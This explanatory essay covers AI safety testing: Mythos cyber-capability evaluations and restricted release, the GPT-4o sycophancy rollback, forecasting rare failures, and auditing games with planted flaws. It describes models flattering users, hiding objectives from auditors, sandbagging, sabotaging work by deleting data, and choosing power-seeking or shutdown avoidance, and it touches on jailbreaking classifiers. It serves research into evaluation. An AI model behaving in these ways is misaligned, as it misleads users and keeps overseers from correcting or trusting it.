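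### What "cannot rule out" commits a developer to

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several other developers reached similar conclusions in 2025 and added safeguards because they could not rule out the danger.

In a "rule-out" test, the developer picks a task that any model with the dangerous ability should be able to do. If the model fails, the developer has evidence that it lacks the ability. The developer learns much less if the model succeeds, because it may still lack something else that an attacker would need. As models pass more of these tests, developers lose this evidence of safety but still have no proof of danger. The most direct way to get that proof would be to watch novices try to make a real weapon, which no responsible researcher would arrange, and substitutes such as the 2025 trial produce results with wide uncertainty intervals.

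A developer that "cannot rule out" an ability normally applies the same safeguards as if the model had it. For the first biological threshold, Anthropic uses classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, controls on who can get an exemption from them, and security against theft of the weights. Saying "cannot rule out" does not commit a developer to withholding the model or specify a probability. A company could honestly say it whether it thought the chance that the model had the ability was 5% or 95%. Anthropic calls the remaining risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible", without giving a figure.

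It also says that it may analyse a threshold in less detail once the matching safeguards are in place. This is reasonable if the safeguards work, but the case for release then depends less on the biology tests and more on how well the filters resist jailbreaks.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the restricted release

Testers can get much closer to the real danger in cybersecurity than in biology, because a model can attack a simulated network by itself but needs a person to grow cells. The tests measured the ability to find software flaws and to build exploits, which are working methods for taking advantage of those flaws.

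Mythos Preview solved all 35 puzzles that Anthropic used from a public hacking benchmark in each of ten attempts, so Anthropic no longer considers that benchmark informative. Given general descriptions of 1,507 known flaws in real software, it reproduced 83% of them, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also tested whether it could build working exploits from crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser with some of its protections removed. Opus 4.6 had earlier succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably, mostly by using the same two flaws, and it still did much better than earlier models when the testers removed those flaws.

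*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports independent tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The Institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. But the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

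Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, explain that the model's skill with exploits was one of the main reasons. They were most worried that it could combine partial exploits into a complete attack. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used the model only for cybersecurity, and committed $100 million in usage credits. Flaws in widely used software can go unfixed for years, and Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair them before attackers had a comparable tool.

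Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit building, and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several benchmarks and its public release caused no disaster. Part of the confusion arose because some early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

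Epoch AI found less evidence of a leap in finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but much of this could reflect a sudden rise in company spending on the search. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its main advantages may be that it raises fewer false alarms overall and is better at judging which flaws are serious. The restricted release is therefore easier to justify by the model's ability to exploit flaws than by its ability to find them.

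### One model, two levels of access

On June 9, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had new classifiers. Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Less than three months before the release, Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for making such a model public, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out.

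When a Fable classifier flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model by distillation, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Splitting access this way applies the threshold to what each person can get from the model rather than what the model could do without safeguards. A hospital programmer using Fable gets the full model for ordinary code and the weaker Opus 4.8 for anything that looks like an attack, while a vetted security firm gets the full model for both.

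This only works if the classifiers withstand attempts to evade them. They kept Fable from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks, but nobody tried to evade them in that test. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak before the release, although the UK Institute made progress towards one in brief initial testing. Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5.

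Anthropic first broadened its restrictions on biology. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough, because models could now do more real scientific work and it had begun to worry about well-resourced attackers. It therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 and planned to lift this restriction for a small group of researchers. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company had cut these blocks by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that could serve either medicine or weapons. The arrangement has continued with the November versions, which are again one model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can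 apply for Mythos.

### How weak testing makes a model look safe

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through good prompts, suitable tools and enough time and computing power. A model that builds a working exploit clearly has the ability to do so, but one that fails may have an ability that the testers didn't bring out. Poor elicitation therefore nearly always makes a model look less capable, and so safer, than it is.

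Testing a model only a few times can miss a dangerous ability, and a real attacker who can easily retry needs only one success. Suppose a model completes a simulated attack 30% of the time. A tester who tries once has a 70% chance of seeing it fail, and one who tries three times still has a 34% chance of seeing only failures. Even ten failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 26%.

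The software around the model can matter just as much. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make a piece of code run faster. A 200-fold speedup counts as eight hours of skilled work, and a 300-fold speedup as 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the standard software and 427-fold with an experimental version, so the same model fell below the lower threshold or well above the higher one depending on the software used. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that a bug had been limiting how much text some models could take in at once. It reran the affected tests on Opus 4.6, and its conclusions did not change.

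Computing power has a similar effect. UK AISI let models process up to 100 million tokens in each simulated attack. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, and UK AISI expects it would do better with more tokens. In April, the model failed to complete UK AISI's other simulation, an attack on an industrial site. UK AISI later tested a newer version, which completed that attack in three of ten attempts and the attack on a company network in six of ten. The model's name had not changed, so a company that tests one version and releases a later one may be relying on outdated results.

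Developers can reduce these errors. Anthropic runs many of its tests on a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, adjusts its prompts after studying failures, and uses the highest score from several versions. These methods don't help much if a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly.

The results of an uplift study also depend on how well its participants draw out the model's abilities. In the 2025 laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone is not the solution. Zhang found that models working alone often beat novices who had their help. Testing untrained participants is a fair way to measure what a typical novice could do today, but it can badly underestimate what a patient group with one skilled user could do. For this reason, Hong and colleagues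 advise against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Thresholds that developers set, test and revise

These weaknesses strengthen the case for acting before there is proof, because tests tend to understate ability and even a well-run trial can miss a doubling of the odds. A company can loosen a safeguard that turns out to be too strict, as Anthropic did with its biology filters within two months, but it cannot take back help it has already given to an attacker. The drawback was that biologists with harmless questions had to use a weaker model during those two months.

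Even critics who accept all of this can object that the company selling the model also sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has passed. The Mythos Preview system card supports their objection, because Anthropic states in a footnote that its decision to withhold the model was not based on the requirements of its own safety policy. The most important restriction was therefore voluntary, and Anthropic could have released the model without breaking its written rules.

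Anthropic also says it will probably reword its second biological threshold, which, read literally, covers any model that gives expert teams "significant help". It acknowledges that Mythos Preview and many other models already do this by making people more productive in general. Anthropic says it meant a much larger change, like constant access to a world-leading expert. That may well be true, since a good search engine might also count as significant help. But it is difficult to check a company's explanation of what a rule meant when the explanation comes after its own model has met the literal wording.

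A third threshold concerns models that speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Mythos Preview beat the best human results on all the automated research tasks that Anthropic had used to rule this out. The company concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, mainly because staff who used it every day did not find it close to replacing them. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought it could already replace a junior researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, but it did not. Anthropic's measure of its models' general ability had also begun to rise between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the calculation split the timeline. The company attributed this to human research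 that it could not describe publicly, although it gave outside reviewers more detail.

Anthropic admits that it is less confident in this conclusion than it was for any earlier model, and that its judgements increasingly depend on subjective impressions. The dispute continued with later models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the same threshold under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

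Self-assessment can be defended on the grounds that developers know their models best, and critics can make these objections only because Anthropic published the details. A threshold written two years before a model exists will also probably need changing, but the timing of the change matters. Hong and colleagues lowered the mark for success in one of their tasks after the trial had ended, but before they knew which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour one result. A developer who rewords a threshold after seeing its model's scores could choose wording that favours the result it wants.

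Outside testers can provide some independence. The UK Institute, METR and Epoch AI all tested Mythos Preview, but Anthropic still made the final judgement on its own thresholds. The industry's Frontier Model Forum helped to fund the laboratory trial, which made the trial less independent, although the Forum had no authority over its design.

Bengio and colleagues list uplift studies, paired with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, among the most urgent research for biological and chemical security. The thresholds may be harder to produce than the studies, because experts do not agree on how much help to a novice is too much. Suppose 100 people try to make a weapon and each has a 1% chance of success. If AI multiplies that chance by 1.42, the trial's estimate for a typical task, the expected number of successes rises from 1 to 1.42. A larger trial could make that estimate more precise,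 but someone would still have to decide whether an extra 0.42 expected successes was acceptable.

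## A failure that testing missed: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began to roll out an update of GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and four days later began to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, Bloomberg reported that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

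The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Tests for dangerous abilities could not have caught this, because the update gave the model no dangerous new ability.

### What changed in training

When OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models by reinforcement learning, it scores each answer on several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

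The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users score the honest answer at 0.5 and the flattering one at 0.9. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Training then pushes the model toward flattery, even though only the weighting has changed.

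The update also added newer data and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that isolates the cause.

### The checks before release

OpenAI described four kinds of check that a new version of ChatGPT's model goes through:

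| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels to use | Some testers thought it "slightly off" |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide | OpenAI mentions no failure |
| A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

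None of these checks measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The A/B test was an especially poor check on this update because it measured users' approval, which the new reward signal had also trained the model to increase. Flattery could therefore improve the model's results in both training and the test.

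OpenAI then had to choose between good test results and a few experts' unease. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call". In *2nd May 2025*, Willison wrote that the biggest miss was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the people who had used the model. In OpenAI's defence, a company that stopped a release whenever somebody felt uneasy would release very little. Unease is more useful as a reason to delay a release for a few days and investigate the cause.

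Accounts differ on how vague the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The New York Times later reported that the team responsible for the model's tone had called the new version too sycophantic, and that managers approved it anyway because users came back more often, according to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. If the Times is right, OpenAI had people who could detect the problem but no rule that let them stop a release.

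### Withdrawal and repair

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. OpenAI watched early use and decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Withdrawing the update did not end the problem, because the restored version, from March, also had trouble with sycophancy, according to The Decoder. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, the Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that OpenAI's leaders had received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI noticed the sudden change in April within days but had more difficulty seeing a fault that had been growing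 for longer.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B test results looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some versions early and promised to announce small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

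### A failure researchers could already measure

A public test for sycophancy had existed for about 18 months. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants, two of them OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in four ways:

- They asked for feedback on an argument, a poem or a solution to a mathematics problem, and mentioned that the user liked or disliked it. The assistants praised work more when the user liked it.
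- They challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- They had the user suggest a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure. This reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Meta's Llama 2.
- They asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked directly.

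Sharma and colleagues also looked for the cause. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a set of human ratings used in training, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user. They then fitted this model:

P(people prefer answer A) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature than answer B, −1 if it has less and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight people seem to give that feature, and σ turns the total into a probability. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors. No single feature shifted the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, such as from 50% to 56%. This bias is small in any one comparison, but training on ratings repeats it many thousands of times. People also valued truthfulness, so ratings do not always favor flattery.

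Later work supports the view that training after the initial stage (post-training) matters for sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 versions of open models from five families. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training and present in every version after it. They also found a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin, so changing how people rate answers may not remove all sycophancy.

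OpenAI could have run the 2023 test, but a good score might not have ruled out sycophancy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested a model with several personas and found that a persona's readiness to change factual answers did not necessarily predict how much it praised users' work. Experts also disagree substantially about which behaviours count as sycophancy, although they agree it is a significant problem, according to a 2026 survey cited in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026).

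Sycophancy has continued since the update. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) tested how often models reversed their opinions on everyday choices after learning only that the user disagreed. Reversal rates ranged from 5% to 56%, and more capable models tended to reverse less often.

### What clean tests can show

Suppose OpenAI had tested for sycophancy and found none. How much would that have proved? If a model fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* independent test conversations are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

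(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 10,000 test conversations without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, that would mean 30,000 failures a day, though the true number could be zero. To lower this upper bound to one failure a day, the company would need 300 million such test conversations, as many as its users have in three days.

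The bound also assumes that test conversations resemble real ones and that the tester recognises every failure. The April review failed on the second assumption. Sycophancy in the update was common enough for users to notice within days. If even 5% of replies had been clearly sycophantic, a sample of 100 would have had less than a 1% chance of containing none. A small test would have been enough if testers had scored replies for sycophancy.

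Sample size matters more for the rarer and more serious effects on particular users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.03% of messages show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At that message rate, a random sample of 10,000 messages would have about a 5% chance of containing no such messages. Yet 0.15% of 500 million weekly users is 750,000 people.

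### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test that finds no failures contains more information than the 3/*n* rule uses, because some queries come closer to causing a failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a particular query produces the unwanted behaviour on any one attempt. A query that got a harmless answer when tried once might get a harmful answer once in every 150 attempts.

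Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. In a deployment with a million queries, *Q*(1,000,000) is therefore a rough guide to the worst query anybody will send. For sufficiently large *n*, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, suggests a straight line:

−ln(−ln *Q*(*n*)) = *c* + *d* × ln *n*

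Jones and colleagues find *c* and *d* by fitting the line to the ten test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. They then extend it to a much larger *n*. Suppose a developer measures the first two rows below, where −ln *Q* halves each time *n* grows tenfold. The last two rows continue the pattern:

| One query in | −ln *Q* | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | About 1 in 22,000 | Measured |
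| 1,000 | 5 | About 1 in 150 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 8% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.25 | 29% | Forecast |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably have seen no failure. The forecast for 100,000 queries is that one will probably produce a failure more than a quarter of the times it is asked.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of queries asking for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. For the worst-query tests more generally, they reported 72%. Across all settings, the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off.

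A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, while a simpler method, which fits a curve to all the test queries instead of the top ten, did so 72% of the time. The forecasts also worked when there was no attacker. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet system prompts for different jobs and personalities, and forecast how likely the worst prompt was to make it choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

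Many unlikely failures can also add up. If query *i* has elicitation probability *pᵢ*, the chance of at least one failure among *n* queries is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*)

This can approach 100% even when no single query is likely to work, so a developer cannot remove the risk just by fixing the few worst queries.

The forecasts extended to at most a thousand times as many queries as the test set, but ChatGPT's traffic can be many thousands of times larger than a test. They also depend on people continuing to send the same kinds of query. OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, which is the kind of change that a forecast from old queries would miss. The developer also has to define the unwanted behaviour before forecasting it, and in April 2025 OpenAI's release process had no measure of sycophancy to extrapolate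 from.

### Warnings in users' posts

Users' posts can reveal a problem that nobody has defined. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 137,154 posts on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum from December 2022 to November 2025. They used software to group the posts into recurring themes without a predefined list. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about companionship or attachment rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both trends turned upwards around May 13, 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. Other product changes happened around the same time, so Dai and colleagues do not claim that the model caused the rise.

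They then asked how soon someone watching the forum could have noticed. Their monitoring method, PuLSE, checks each day whether a chosen theme has grown more than 5% above its earlier level. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on 100 independent days, would raise at least one false alarm more than 99% of the time. PuLSE instead uses a test that keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a set limit, here 10%, however long the monitoring runs.

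When run on the old posts in order, it raised an alert about therapy on October 29, 2024, almost six months before the sycophantic update. A few news outlets were already writing about chatbots as therapists that autumn, mostly through individual stories, and OpenAI had mentioned emotional reliance as a possible concern in August. But the earliest report of "ChatGPT-induced psychosis" that Dai and colleagues found appeared in Rolling Stone in May 2025.

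The warning looks clearer in hindsight than it would have at the time, because the researchers chose the therapy theme by hand, knowing what came later. When they used themes learned only from ChatGPT's first 16 weeks, there was no alert. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same time as the therapy posts, and few people would have seen that as a danger. The therapy alert was a reason to investigate but was not evidence of harm, since about 20% of the therapy posts that did not also mention companionship told a story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts.

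The forum did show how much this kind of use mattered to people. OpenAI's economists classified only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as being about companionship or social and emotional issues. But in the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, at least 406 of 1,332 posts complaining about the change, or 30%, involved emotional engagement. A company that judged the importance of emotional use by its share of messages would have badly underestimated the reaction.

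#### Wider monitoring and its errors

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, extended the idea beyond one product. They used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and it marked 575,000 as describing harm or distress connected with AI. Expert lists of hazards tend to overlook several of the resulting categories, and the posts showed growing concern about grief over discontinued AI companions.

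Two researchers checked 100 posts, half of which the model had marked as describing an AI harm. The model's precision was 70%, so about 35 of the 50 marked posts did describe one. Its recall, the share of true cases it caught, was 97%, which implies that it missed about one true case among the 50 unmarked posts. But in the full collection, unmarked posts outnumbered marked ones by about nine to one. If one in 50 of the roughly five million unmarked posts was a true case, the model missed about 100,000 and caught about 400,000, so its recall would be about 80%. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single missed post.

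Reports of severe harm are scarcer and harder to interpret. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) examined 185 accounts from people who believed chatbot use had harmed someone's mental health. The researchers used these self-selected reports because no surveillance data existed, and they did not try to estimate how common such harm is or determine whether chatbots caused it. Medical researchers have long used such reports to decide which drug side effects to study properly.

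### Before release or after

Testing before release can protect all users, but only from behaviour that the developer has thought to measure. Monitoring works at the scale of real use and can reveal problems that nobody has identified yet, but only after they have affected some users. Monitoring also depends on people noticing and reporting problems. Reports on Reddit come from a user base that is younger, more often male and better educated than the general population. Users who enjoy flattery also have little reason to complain about it. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* presents a theoretical model of a related effect, in which people check an answer less carefully when it confirms what they already believe.

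Monitoring is most useful when the developer can act on what it finds. OpenAI could restore an older model in about a day, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

Monitoring and testing work better together, because monitoring can show developers what to test for. An alert in October 2024 could have led OpenAI to read a sample of therapy conversations, decide which replies were unacceptable and write a test for them well before April. That test could then have protected people who had not yet used the new version. Developers have also begun to use automated behavioural audits, in which one AI model searches another before release for problems that users have not yet encountered.

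## Testing the auditors with planted flaws

When auditors find nothing wrong with a model, the model may be sound or they may have missed something. To test the auditors, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask auditors who do not know what it is to find it. The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

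### How the flaw was planted

The hidden objective was to please reward models. A reward model is a program that learns from people's ratings and then scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. It can give high scores for the wrong reasons, and a model that knows this can exploit it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the flawed model in the same three stages:

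1. The model trained on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models gave high scores to recipes with chocolate in them, numbers with needless decimals and answers that ended by recommending a film.
2. Further training favoured answers that exploited the biases. The researchers left five biases out of this stage, and the model learned to exploit those as well. It had apparently picked up a general aim and not just a list of habits.
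3. Another AI model questioned it about its aims, and the researchers trained it to prefer answers that gave nothing away. Its rate of confession fell to nearly zero.

The planted flaw exaggerates one that occurs naturally. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, for example, also came from training that rewarded the wrong thing.

### What auditors need to see

Anthropic later gave the original challenge to AI agents, which can repeat it many times without remembering the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. The agents tended to fixate on their first guess. When many agents worked in parallel and another step combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The tools key to success were a search of the model's training data and interpretability tools, which translate a network's internal activity into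 something people can read. Outside auditors have neither unless the developer provides them.

The replication also suggests that studying a model's outputs may not be enough to find its flaws. Two methods that use only outputs had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, but they revealed almost nothing about the biases in the rebuilt one. An interpretability tool found an internal feature that became active when the model exploited a bias, though the researchers are unsure whether an auditor who did not already know about the bias would have understood the feature.

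*AuditBench* tests auditors on many more flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing it, and trained the models to conceal it in two ways, which makes 56 models. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it submitted ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right, though a real auditor would still have to work out which one.

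With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. Adding software that automatically gave the model a wide variety of prompts helped most, raising the rate to 58.0%. Interpretability tools helped less and sometimes lowered the success rate. One tool that pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty cut the rate to 22.3%, because the model then often reported faults it didn't have, which misled the auditor.

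This seems to contradict the earlier result, in which looking inside the model was key, but a tool's usefulness depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. Across all tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool added more than about two percentage points to chat alone. Looking inside the model did help in some individual cases. In one model biased against AI regulation, the auditor found the bias once in 16 attempts with chat and eight times with a tool that reads internal features. The argument for giving auditors wide access is therefore that nobody knows beforehand which tool a particular flaw will require.

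### False alarms

An auditor who declares every model flawed will never miss a flaw, and the tests above could not penalise this because every model in them was flawed. False alarms matter most when real flaws are rare. Suppose one model in 20 is flawed, and an audit catches 90% of the flawed models but wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 45 of the 50 flawed ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so about two thirds of its warnings are mistaken.

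*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute that included harmless models as well as sandbagging ones. A sandbagging model conceals how capable it is, so it could score below a capability threshold that its true abilities exceed. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests, and three were harmless but could have odd habits, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious. A second team had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers and internal activity. It caught one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.

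The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It classified two of the five correctly, still slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from guessing at random. But training on a single correct worked example was enough to bring out the full ability of every sandbagging model. This sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was a poor way to tell the two kinds apart. A developer can still use it before a capability test without knowing whether the model is sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now, but warn that their artificial sandbaggers may be easier to correct than a model that sandbags without being made to.

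Anthropic had better results with an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work for Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. One researcher, helped by an automated auditor, had two hours to classify the five models and got them all right. Random guessing would achieve this one time in 32. The researcher put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each harmless model.

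The automated auditor alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had detected sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but its final report averaged results over thousands of conversations, which hid the evidence. The researcher found that evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

| Test | Auditor | Flaws found | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
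| Hidden objective | Four human teams | By 3 of 4 teams | None in the test |
| Hidden objective | AI agents, single or combined | 13% or 42% of attempts | None in the test |
| *AuditBench* | AI agent, chat only or best tool | 35.5% or 58.0% of attempts | None in the test |
| Sandbagging, before training was allowed | Human team | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Open sabotage | One person with an AI auditor | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

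The last two rows involve very few models. Catching three saboteurs out of three is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 37%, and raising no false alarms on two harmless models is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. Treutlein and colleagues also did not train their saboteurs to hide, and they claim only that their audit would catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company.

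### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

Planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise on their own. Researchers usually add them at the end of training by briefly training the model on one subject, which changes a small part of the network in a way that interpretability tools can often detect. A flaw that develops gradually over months of training may leave no such mark. The auditors in most of these games also know there is a flaw to find, so they keep looking.

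In other ways, planted flaws are harder to find than accidental ones. Most of the models in these games were trained to defeat auditors, which wouldn't be true of a model with an accidental flaw. Nobody had trained GPT-4o to conceal its flattery, and users noticed it within days. Taylor and colleagues add that a model with directly planted sandbagging never has to reason about it, so there is no written reasoning for a monitor to catch. A model that decided to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might adapt to the auditors and be harder to catch than any model in the games.

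The detection rates are therefore weak evidence of how many natural flaws an audit would find. They are more useful for comparing tools, although a tool that works on one kind of planted flaw may fail on another. There is some direct evidence that the methods work on natural behaviour. Anthropic's agents found several traits of its Claude 4 models that nobody had planted, including a tendency towards spiritual themes that the company calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

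### Petri and automated audits

The automated auditor in the sabotage test was Petri, which Anthropic released as free software in October 2025. A researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences, for example that an agent comes across private information that could clear somebody of blame. One AI model, the auditor, then acts out the scenario with the model under test over many turns, playing the users and making up the results of any tools the model uses. Another model, the judge, scores the conversation for traits such as deception, flattery and willingness to help with harm. Anthropic says that testing an idea about a model's behaviour this way takes only minutes of a researcher's time.

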